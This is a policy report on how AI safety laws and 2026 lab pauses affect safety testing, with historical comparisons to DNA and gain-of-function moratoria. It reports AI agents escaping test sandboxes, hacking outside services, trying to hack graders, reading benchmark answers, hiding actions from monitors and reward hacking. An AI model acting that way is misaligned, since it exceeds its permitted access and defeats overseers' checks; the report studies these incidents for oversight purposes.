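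Labs sometimes delay work for reasons broader than a test result. Anthropic said it decided to delay pretraining by six weeks independently of any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up with development.

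A worrying result can also lead a company to strengthen a model's safeguards and release it anyway. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, without the safeguards Anthropic adds in production, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. Anthropic released it in September with stronger biological safeguards and a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks. This may have been the right decision, since the public uses the model with its safeguards on. Counting only delayed models would miss this effect of testing.

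It is often unclear what test result would stop a release. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's review of Anthropic's November system card, describes an exercise in which teams of experts used Mythos 5.2 on difficult biological tasks. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the company's second threshold for biological and chemical weapons. thezvi agrees, but objects that Anthropic hasn't explained how high the numbers would need to be to reach it. If a company chooses the pass mark after seeing the result, commercial pressure can affect the choice, even when everyone involved is honest.

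### What the testing laws require

The European Union has the strongest testing rules in force. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate their models and reduce serious risks. This category normally begins at 10²⁵ operations of training compute. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026. Companies can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice published in 2025. Companies that sign it must bring in qualified independent evaluators under specified conditions.

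The Code is stricter on external testing than the companies' own policies, so a company that has signed it has less freedom to skip outside tests for convenience. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's promise of external tests "as appropriate" and OpenAI's "when available and feasible".

The Act doesn't specify whether it covers models that a company uses only internally. The Code is more specific. Delaney and colleagues explain that it counts a company's own use of a model as "use" and requires companies to tell the EU's AI Office how they have used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. But *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that laws like the Act follow product regulation in assuming that duties begin when a product reaches the market. An American lab that kept a model to itself for a year might therefore have very few duties to European regulators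 during that time.

#### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 explicitly covers internal deployment. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Developers must also report on these risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

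SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the tests. A company has to describe its approach and follow it, so one with a weak framework can comply by doing very little. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), fines go up to $1 million per violation, and it isn't clear what counts as a violation. That maximum is a millionth of the value of a trillion-dollar company. The law probably works more through publicity than through fines, since a company would be embarrassed to break its own published promises.

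The Hugging Face break-in exposed another gap. Goyal and colleagues report that it didn't trigger SB 53's incident reporting, because the law's definition of an incident focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. Treating tests differently makes some sense, since a duty to disclose bad results can discourage testing. But a model that breaks into another company's servers has caused harm outside the test, and the law could require reports of such cases without covering everything that happens in a simulation.

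New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Its text is substantially identical to California's, and it applies to many of the same companies, so it may not change their testing much.

Starting in 2028, Illinois' SB 315 will require large developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with the law's rules on safety frameworks. An auditor could discover that a company promised to test its models before internal use and didn't. But a company whose framework promised only an easy test could run that test and pass the audit without knowing much about its model.

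| Law | When it applies | What it requires of testing | Does it reach internal deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Enforceable since August 2026 | Model evaluations; independent evaluators for companies that sign the Code, under specified conditions | Partly: unclear in the Act, more explicit in the Code |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A published framework, which the company must follow | Yes, but the company chooses the tests |
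| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Much the same as California | Yes, in the same way |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | A framework that describes the use of outside assessors; a yearly compliance audit | Only as far as the framework has to cover it |

### Have these laws changed anything?

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that it was too early to assess in detail how the new requirements would affect risk management. No comparison of testing before and after one of these laws has since become widely known. New York's law and Illinois' audit requirement have not yet taken effect, so no such comparison is possible for them.

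The laws appear to have affected paperwork. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 reports tests under both its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, and its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with SB 53. The company would almost certainly have run many of the same tests without the second document. A legal duty can still be useful without increasing testing, because it makes it harder for the company to drop the tests later.

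The timing suggests that accidents have mattered more than laws. SB 53 had been in force for half a year when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI dates its stronger safeguards and alignment requirements from that incident. But European enforcement began the following month, so OpenAI may have had both in mind, and a company has an obvious reason to describe its changes as voluntary.

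### What pending bills and the White House accord would add

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would create a federal version of these rules. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, companies that train frontier models would have to publish information about those models, write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations. The Act would also replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, so the Illinois audits might never begin.

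Under the bill, the government would license competing verifiers rather than prescribe particular tests, and could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved inadequate. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this model of regulation, argues that it lets testing methods keep up with the science. This is an advantage over a fixed list of tests. But companies may choose the most lenient verifier, as theories of certification predict, and the government may learn of the problem only after an accident. Hawley's S. 2938 would avoid this by having the government run the tests.

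The AI Kill Switch Act mostly covers what happens after something goes wrong. Large developers would have to keep the ability to slow or shut down their systems, and the government could audit whether they had obeyed an emergency order. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists no requirement to test models for dangerous capabilities before release. A company would need to check that its shutdown system worked, a useful but narrow safety test. The bill also applies only to companies that sell access to their systems and earn at least $500 million a year from them, so a lab that kept its most powerful model internal might not have to maintain a kill switch for that model.

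OpenAI presents its November agreements with outside assessors as support for the audits it promised in the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The voluntary accord may have contributed to more testing within two months. But OpenAI was also under pressure from the break-ins, Altman's earlier promise and a lawsuit by California, any of which might have been enough to prompt the agreements.

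### Telling the effect of a pause from the effect of a duty to test

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause development and create a federal department to test models. If testing increased after it passed, a duty to test alone might have produced the same increase, though supporters would probably credit the pause.

Suppose labs test a model for an average of four weeks before internal use, and this rises to ten weeks under a law with both a pause and a duty to test. Over the same period, the average rises from four weeks to nine at similar labs with only a duty to test, and from four to seven at labs with neither, because accidents have made everyone more careful. Of the six extra weeks under the law with both, three come from the general trend, two from the duty and one from the pause. If we compared only the averages before and after that law, we would attribute all six weeks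 to it.

These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to get. There are only a few frontier labs, and most sell their models in California, New York and Europe. A lab that improves its tests to satisfy one regulator will usually use the same tests everywhere, so the labs that a law doesn't cover aren't a clean comparison group. Meta declined to sign the EU's Code of Practice in 2025, but it differs from OpenAI and Anthropic in too many other ways for a comparison to show much about the Code's effect.

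Testing requirements can also cause delays. OpenAI says its new safety requirements slow down its releases. If a regulator required a test that took six months, or one that no current model could pass, the requirement would work much like a pause. Someone who later saw a long delay and a lot of testing might wrongly conclude that the delay had given the lab time to test.

The American bill might make it easier to separate the effect of a pause from that of required testing. The pause would begin a few months before the federal testing programme was working, and the programme would continue after the pause ended. If testing rose immediately, the department's tests couldn't be the direct cause, though labs might be preparing for them. If testing fell when the pause ended, even though labs still had a duty to test, that would be better evidence that the pause had affected testing. To make either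 comparison, regulators would need to start collecting figures on test length, staff and safety compute before the law took effect.

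## What AI companies did when they paused work in 2026

No law has yet halted a frontier lab, but OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their own work in 2026. These voluntary pauses are the closest anyone has come to observing what happens to safety testing when development stops. They are poor experiments because they were short, most followed an accident, and outsiders know about them mainly from the companies' own posts.

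### The July incidents

The accidents happened while the models were taking safety tests. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment while working on the ExploitGym benchmark and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Amodei described the agents as a collective that attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the grader, the system that scored its work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar collective could take over the entire internet.

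OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, and on 30 July Anthropic reported that it had found three break-ins by Claude models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that an outside evaluator had mistakenly left its test environment connected to the internet, so the models didn't have to break out of it. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, and in one case the made-up target shared a name with a real website. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported another case, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet after testers had deliberately given it access.

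In all of Anthropic's cases, Claude was running without its usual cyber safeguards. The danger of such tests grows with the number of runs. If, for example, one run in 5,000 ends with the model attacking a real system, an evaluator who does 10,000 runs has about an 86% chance (1 − 0.9998¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) of causing at least one such attack. Anthropic points out that evaluators run cyber tests many thousands of times.

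### OpenAI's halt in July and August

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes this step. It interrupted training, and many evaluations must have stopped too, because testers can hardly examine an AI agent without letting it run code. The company restored a more secure way to run code fairly quickly and then decided case by case which work could restart.

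OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and announced the pause only after it ended. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while it used smaller training runs and evaluations to study how its models behaved and whether the new safeguards worked. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), but was still holding back some small experimental runs on 1 September.

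As of 18 August, OpenAI still had many jobs to move to more secure computers, and it was moving safety and alignment work first. This priority is the best evidence in its account that it tried to protect safety research during the pause. But only some of the evaluations of Astra, its next model, met the new requirements by then, so others presumably had to wait.

The break-in, which did not involve Astra, was only part of the reason for the slowdown. OpenAI also had early test evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's safety policy. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing a model over cyber concerns.

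#### New tests during the delay

OpenAI tested Astra's hacking skills more thoroughly while it paused parts of the model's development. Astra got a perfect score on the ExploitBench benchmark, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During this test, Astra also found and used two flaws that V8's maintainers hadn't known about. After experts tested the model further, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

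OpenAI also based a test on the July accident. It gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment and placed honeypots, which are tempting but forbidden targets, nearby. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to access the honeypots in 56% of the tests when it ran without production safeguards, while Astra never tried to access them.

This is encouraging, but a score of zero is stronger evidence after many tests than after a few. A model that attacks 6% of the time still has about a 5% chance of making no attempt in 50 tests. A model might also recognise a trap modelled on a famous accident. OpenAI's system card for Astra reports further alignment tests and new rounds of automated red-teaming. The company would have done some of this testing before any major release, so not all of it resulted from the delay.

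#### The cost of the new safeguards

Before it restarted the large run, OpenAI isolated its research computers more strictly from the internet and extended its automated monitoring to cover all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

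OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. With a fixed supply of chips, a lab can then do only about 83% (1 ÷ 1.2) as much of that work, which over a year is equivalent to stopping it for almost nine weeks. The safeguards may therefore slow OpenAI down more than the two-week pause did, although the added computing varies a lot between tasks.

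OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting the large run. The model was built on the company's largest training run yet, which used more than 100,000 AI chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The run OpenAI had held back was for later versions of Astra, so holding it back may not have delayed this release. Gina Neff, who heads a technology research centre at the University of Cambridge, called the August announcement "the case for safety by press release", according to the technology site tbreak. She also asked whether voluntary safeguards work without government oversight.

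### The September pause

OpenAI's next pause explicitly included evaluations. On 20 September, an agent in a training run had to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using a stored copy of the web. Its search tool returned nothing useful, so it tried other search engines, guessed that the task came from the public benchmark BrowseComp, and looked for the answer in the benchmark's files. It also found a gap in the network filters that let it reach the live internet and a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* describes these steps.

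OpenAI permanently stopped training that model. It then decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a model that already exists. "With tool-use" might apply to all three activities or only to inference. In both cases, the pause covered tests in which a model acts as an agent, which are often the most informative. If the phrase applies only to inference, the pause covered every evaluation of those models.

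OpenAI's pause was to last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more red-teaming. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account of how agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The agents also found ways to communicate with each other when they were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI repaired the flaws and said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

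One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, and could have let attackers run their own code on other companies' systems, so the exercise also helped people outside OpenAI. The exercise is the clearest example from 2026 of a pause leading to tests that found serious problems. OpenAI could have run it without stopping training, but would have had less reason to hurry.

The exercise is also hard to reconcile with a complete pause on evaluation. An agent that attacks a network is using tools, so OpenAI must either have made an exception for this work or used weaker models. A law that paused evaluation with the same wording would also need an exception, or the lab could not run the tests required to end the pause.

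OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. It counts the pause as 11 days, which means it counts from 20 September, the day of the incident. It later decided to stop its other work, so the wider pause was probably shorter. The company announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They had found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The review was done earlier in 2026, so it doesn't show how well the September repairs worked, but it suggests that OpenAI's own tests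 had missed serious problems.

### OpenAI's safety cases and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In its report on the September incident, OpenAI admitted that its safety case for the training run, an evidence-based argument that the run was safe, had relied on the model having no access to the live internet. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes a safety case for every frontier reinforcement learning run.

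A safety case for training might claim that the run will not harm anyone outside the company. The developer could support this by arguing that the model can't reach the internet and that monitors would detect it if it did. Each argument needs evidence, such as the results of a red team that tried to get out. If new evidence contradicts one of the arguments, the developer has to stop and reconsider the whole case.

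In September this worked roughly as intended, because OpenAI had stated the assumption, saw that it was false and stopped the run. But the company had already trained the model relying on a safety case that was wrong about the company's own network. If a law let labs continue training whenever they had a safety case, someone outside the lab would need to check that case.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests. Weeks earlier, it had called the original Astra its most aligned model to date, so good results for one version didn't guarantee good results for the next. A lab can keep testing and training a model while holding back its release. The case is therefore good evidence that tests can delay a product, but it provides little evidence about what happens to testing when training stops.

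### Anthropic's freeze in April

Anthropic first stopped some of its work months before the July incidents. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after staff noticed signs of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward without doing the task. For example, the model wrote notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that didn't mention one.

The underlying problem was with the company's reinforcement learning environments. Each environment consists of a task and the software that scores it, and if the scoring has a flaw, the model can learn to cheat. By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to the ones it used for production models, for about a month.

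During the freeze, the staff who had built the training environments tested and repaired them instead of building new ones. Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use, and repaired ones had to be recertified before they could be used in another training run. The freeze is the best evidence from 2026 that stopping one kind of work can free people to test. However, these staff were checking tasks used in training, not testing a finished model for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic also admits that its reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings as false alarms.

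The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy as part of a security effort that also began in April. Some researchers switched from pretraining or reinforcement learning to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

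This move came before the July incidents and didn't prevent them. Anthropic concedes that the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The 150 engineers mainly protected the company's systems, so counting them as extra safety testers would be wrong. Their transfer is better evidence that a lab can quickly reassign many people when its leaders consider something urgent.

### Anthropic's pauses after the incidents

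After the July incidents, Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused internal ones. Both were running again by 31 August. The company's post gives no start or end dates, but the word "briefly" suggests that the external pause lasted longer than the internal one.

While the tests were on hold, Anthropic built a classifier that automatically detects and blocks an agent's attempts to escape and alerts a person. It also searched transcripts of recent internal evaluations for similar accidents. It found no case of a model breaking out in tests that used its own software for creating sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. But models had exploited several mistakes in how staff had set up the sandboxes.

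Outside evaluators who want to test unreleased models without full cyber safeguards now have to commit to stricter practices. By default, they can't give the model internet access. Before starting, they should ask the model to try to escape its sandbox, ideally with a second sandbox around the first. They should also check that each task has a solution, because an agent given an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around it. They should tell the model that it *should not* use the internet, rather than that it *cannot*, because the latter may turn out to be false.

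These rules are sensible, but they add a lot of work to each evaluation. A government institute can probably manage, but a small university group might give up. The rules could therefore reduce the number of groups testing models, unless labs or governments provide ready-made secure environments.

Anthropic also stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By 31 August it had resumed most of this training, but some environments still needed human review.

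In August Anthropic also published an experiment on what might have caused the incidents. Researchers trained a model on 80 real environments where it could cheat. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's public models didn't misbehave as much in the same simulations. The experiment makes cheating in training a likely cause of such incidents, though the company doesn't think it is the only one.

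### The delay announced in November

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called the delay a precaution and said he might extend it if the safety work hadn't produced adequate results by January. Research and development would continue on a smaller scale during the delay, according to UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*.

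Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and protection work and was moving more than 100 others. It also delayed full internal use of an advanced model so that staff could test it more and strengthen its monitoring. This directly benefits testing at a stage where many laws require little. No accident prompted the delay, so it is the best case for studying the effect of a pause on its own. But the delay had barely begun in early December, and much of the new work was to prevent theft of the model's weights.

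*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches, objects that outsiders can't check the delay because they never saw the original November date. It still argues that some delay did happen, because Anthropic had mentioned the delay in October in the prospectus for its public share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. But it points out that Anthropic kept releasing new models during the autumn. The company's share price rose by about 7% on the morning of the news, although index funds were also about to buy the stock.

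Anthropic's 14-day wait doesn't apply to work on alignment, security or safety, so during those two weeks the model is available for tests but not for research on its successor. A moratorium law would need a similar exemption. The weakness of Anthropic's version is that the company decides which projects count as safety work.

### Which pauses stopped tests, and which freed people to do them

| Pause | Known length | Tests that stopped | Testing that increased |
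|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's freeze on training environments, April | About a month | None reported | Checks of training tasks by the staff who built them |
| OpenAI's halt, July to August | Two weeks for some reinforcement learning; longer for the largest run | Tests of agents at first; probably some Astra tests later | New tests based on the break-in |
| Anthropic's pause on cyber evaluations, summer | Not published; over by 31 August | External cyber tests; internal ones briefly | Checks of the test environments |
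| OpenAI's September pause | At most 11 days | Evaluations with tool use for the strongest models | Red-teaming of the company's containment |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, from November | At least six weeks | None reported | More testing of one model before full internal use |

The pauses that followed accidents stopped tests, while the two pauses that did not follow an accident freed staff for safety work. Stopping tests made sense because events in July had shown that the tests themselves could be dangerous. A lab that paused because of a new law would not have this reason to stop testing, though the law's wording might force it to.

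After the accidents, most of the new work was on containment, meaning whether an agent could get out and whether anyone would notice. This was urgent, but it leaves other important questions open, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Neither company has published how many staff hours or how much computing it used for tests before and during a pause, so we don't know whether the total amount of testing went up or down.

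The effects of these pauses are also impossible to separate from the effects of the accidents. A company whose agents have just broken into five other organisations would probably strengthen its sandboxes even if it kept training, so the summer's events probably make a pause look better for safety work than it would be without an accident. But a pause of 11 days is too short for most people to learn a new job. A legal pause of a year might lead many more engineers to retrain as testers, or their company might lay them off.

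OpenAI could not end its September pause until it had finished red-teaming, so any delay in testing also delayed training. The pause in the American bill would end when a new government department was ready, regardless of how much testing a lab had done. OpenAI's hurry in September is therefore better evidence about the effects of a moratorium that ends when a lab passes a test. But OpenAI chose the test and decided that it had passed, which few people would want a law to allow.

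### The earlier pledges to pause

Before 2026, companies described pausing as a step they would take if tests found a dangerous capability and their safeguards weren't adequate for the risk. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. METR's original comparison of safety policies found that all three it examined set such conditions for halting development and deployment.

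Anthropic weakened parts of this policy as its models improved. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safety requirements before its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that when Anthropic applied the third level to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had set capability thresholds for the fourth but not the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a later revision.

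In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. Its new promise was to delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant, according to Security Careers Help's *Anthropic Abandons Core AI Safety Promise*, which summarises a report in TIME. Under these conditions, the company would have no duty to delay if it believed it was behind a competitor, even if it found the risk significant.

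Yet Anthropic halted more work after it withdrew the promise than it is known to have halted while the promise was in force. Its leaders were still interested in slowing down. In a report published before the July incidents, Anthropic wrote that slowing AI development would "likely be a good thing" if it could be done effectively, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. So the written pledge was a poor guide to what the company would do, and unlike a statute, it was easy to withdraw.

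The pauses of 2026 gave companies less reason to avoid bad test results than such a pledge does, because a break-in at another company is hard to overlook. But if companies pause only after something has gone wrong, the damage next time might not be small.

### What became of the embedded evaluators

Outside evaluators could in principle check whether a company had really paused and what its staff did in the meantime. In September, Amodei promised to give a team of them ongoing, employee-like access to Anthropic, and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would check that Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that the plan gives them access to offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and lets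 them publish their findings with limited confidentiality and security restrictions.

He had a good reason to offer this. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but he wrote that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). The companies also chose what to include and omit in nearly everything they have published about their pauses.

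By the end of November, Amodei had reported that Anthropic was working with embedded evaluators. METR's long study of the company is the most substantial result so far, but it started a month before the promise. OpenAI had matched the promise, but its November agreements fell short of it. Both companies have taken some steps, but it is too early to know whether the evaluators will stay long enough and see enough to act as a check.

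Amodei hopes that good practices will spread as companies compete for staff and customers, which he calls a "race to the top". OpenAI's decision to match his offer gives this some support. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's version of the top is still "woefully inadequate", and that the company also encourages others to race towards superintelligence by competing at the frontier.

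No embedded evaluator is known to have publicly confirmed how long any of the 2026 pauses lasted. Anthropic's delayed pretraining run is a chance to do so. If evaluators are inside the company in January, they could record the day the run starts, how many of the reassigned staff worked on tests, and whether those people kept testing afterwards.

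## What earlier research moratoria did to safety testing

The AI companies' pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, but biologists and nuclear weapons laboratories have worked under halts that lasted years, long enough to reveal what happens to safety experiments after the first urgent repairs. Scientists' experiments to measure a danger often closely resembled the work the moratorium had stopped.

### Recombinant DNA

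Recombinant DNA research joins DNA from different species and usually puts the result into a bacterium, which copies it. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The usual host was *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, so an escaped strain might spread. The eleven signatories admitted that they had little experimental data and were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

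Nobody could punish a scientist who ignored the letter, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the halt as "universally observed", despite protests. It probably helped that the people asking for the halt would have to pause research of their own. *The Asilomar Conference*, a MIRI case study written to draw lessons for AI, recounts that Paul Berg's laboratory had combined DNA from a cancer-causing monkey virus with bacterial DNA in 1972. The natural next step was to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*.

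The letter asked everyone not to make bacteria carrying DNA from cancer viruses, with no exemption for safety experiments. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to oversee a programme of experiments to measure the hazards. These requests were in tension, because testing whether such a bacterium can infect an animal requires making one.

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and recommended going ahead with most experiments under suitable containment. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes how NIH turned this recommendation into detailed guidelines in 1976. The guidelines kept some experiments off limits and set levels of physical and biological containment for the rest. Physical containment ranged from P1, an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists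 work through glove ports in airtight cabinets. Biological containment meant using weakened microbes that are unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

The second requirement encouraged safety testing. NIH had to see data on how well a specially weakened strain survived before certifying it. A laboratory that wanted to do a restricted experiment therefore had a reason to produce those data, or to use a strain that someone else had tested. Economic theory predicts this effect when people can get permission by passing a test.

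#### The polyoma experiment

The rules were less helpful to an experiment that NIH scientists Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin designed to measure the danger directly. They planned to put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes cancer in mice, into bacteria and study its biological effects. Their plan called for a weakened strain of *E. coli* and a P4 laboratory, but such laboratories were scarce. Time's *Doomsday*, written after the guidelines came out, reported that two new P4 facilities were only "almost ready", one in a trailer at NIH and the other in a former germ-warfare laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland.

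On 31 May 1977, a lawyer sued to block the experiment on behalf of a child who lived near Fort Detrick. In July the two sides agreed to pause the case until the government finished an environmental impact statement, which became final in November. The judge refused to grant an injunction on 23 February 1978, more than three and a half years after Berg's letter. In his opinion, reprinted in Environmental Law Reporter as *Mack v. Califano* (1978), he noted that an injunction would have delayed important scientific information.

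The moratorium was not the only cause of this, since the suit relied on environmental law and the voluntary halt had ended by then. But people living near a safety experiment may see it as the danger it is supposed to measure, and they have a point if containment fails.

The results, published in 1979, were largely reassuring. Experts at a workshop in June 1977, while the lawsuit was pending, had already agreed that the laboratory strain *E. coli* K-12 was harmless and that recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Their conclusion became part of the case for relaxing the rules.

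The rules were still slow to change. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson writes that they clearly needed revision within six months but stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years. As NIH's director, he had spent years fighting lawsuits and bills, so he had a motive to blame outsiders, but he also blames NIH for not including a procedure for changing the rules. The revised guidelines, which took effect in January 1979, lowered many containment levels and could be updated regularly. NIH did not propose a formal plan for assessing the risks until that April, nearly five years after Berg's letter had asked for a programme of experiments.

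The federal rules bound only institutions that took federal money. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached the floor of either chamber. Cambridge, Massachusetts, had gone further than the federal rules in 1976 by calling a six-month moratorium on work at the P3 and P4 containment levels at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A board of residents, including a nurse and the owner of a heating oil business, heard more than 75 hours of testimony and recommended allowing the research with a few extra restrictions. The city council adopted the board's report in February 1977. This moratorium was probably easier to end because the board had a specific question to answer.

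### The pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research changes an organism to give it a new or stronger ability. The controversial experiments make viruses more contagious or more deadly, partly to learn which natural mutations to look out for. After two teams made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between mammals, flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to a voluntary halt that lasted about a year.

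The US government imposed its own pause on 17 October 2014 because of a series of accidents at federal laboratories that summer, including ones with anthrax and avian flu. It stopped new funding for projects likely to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful to mammals or more contagious among them through the air. Yet the accidents did not involve gain-of-function studies, as *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) acknowledges. That report is by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advised the government during the pause.

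The government enforced the pause mostly by withholding money. It stopped work under its contracts and asked researchers with grants to pause voluntarily. Grants also had to be renewed, and NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) ruled out continuation funding. According to a 2016 letter released by Judicial Watch (2022), a conservative legal group, officials read the progress report on a coronavirus grant, thought that one of its aims might fall under the pause, and withheld the next year's instalment until they had more information. This kind of enforcement doesn't require laboratory inspections, but it relies on researchers to describe their work honestly. The pause did not cover privately funded research.

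#### Which safety work stopped

The drafters tried to protect public health work by exempting computer modelling, experiments on isolated genes, and tests of natural viruses that were not expected to make the viruses more dangerous. The head of a funding agency could also exempt research that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security.

Researchers complained within days that the pause had stopped useful work. KCUR's *Scientists Fight For Superbug Research As U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014) reports that the virologist Kanta Subbarao wanted to develop a strain of MERS that would make mice ill, because scientists had no rodent in which to test treatments. Her project was meant to protect people, but the pause covered it because it involved making a virus more harmful to a mammal. The flu researcher Stacey Schultz-Cherry said that NIH had told her to stop projects that included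 surveillance of circulating viruses.

She objected to how officials had applied the rule, since the rule itself did not forbid ordinary surveillance. In November, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, confirmed in *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014) that surveillance should continue unless it involved making viruses more dangerous. HHS added that NIH had written to the leaders of 18 projects that might be covered and was still discussing the details with them. By late December, NIH had let some MERS and flu studies resume, according to *NIH Resumes MERS, Flu Studies* (Root, 2014).

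When the pause ended, NIH director Francis Collins said that 21 projects had been paused and that 10 of them had eventually received funding through exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. The exemption of nearly half the projects suggests that the pause initially stopped a lot of research that officials thought should continue.

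Some laboratories replaced the forbidden experiments with safer ones. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* describes how Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team used a system with no live virus to look for mutations that help a bird flu enzyme work in mammalian cells. This work was less risky, but it did not show what the mutations do in live viruses, which the team planned to test once the pause was over.

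#### What the pause produced

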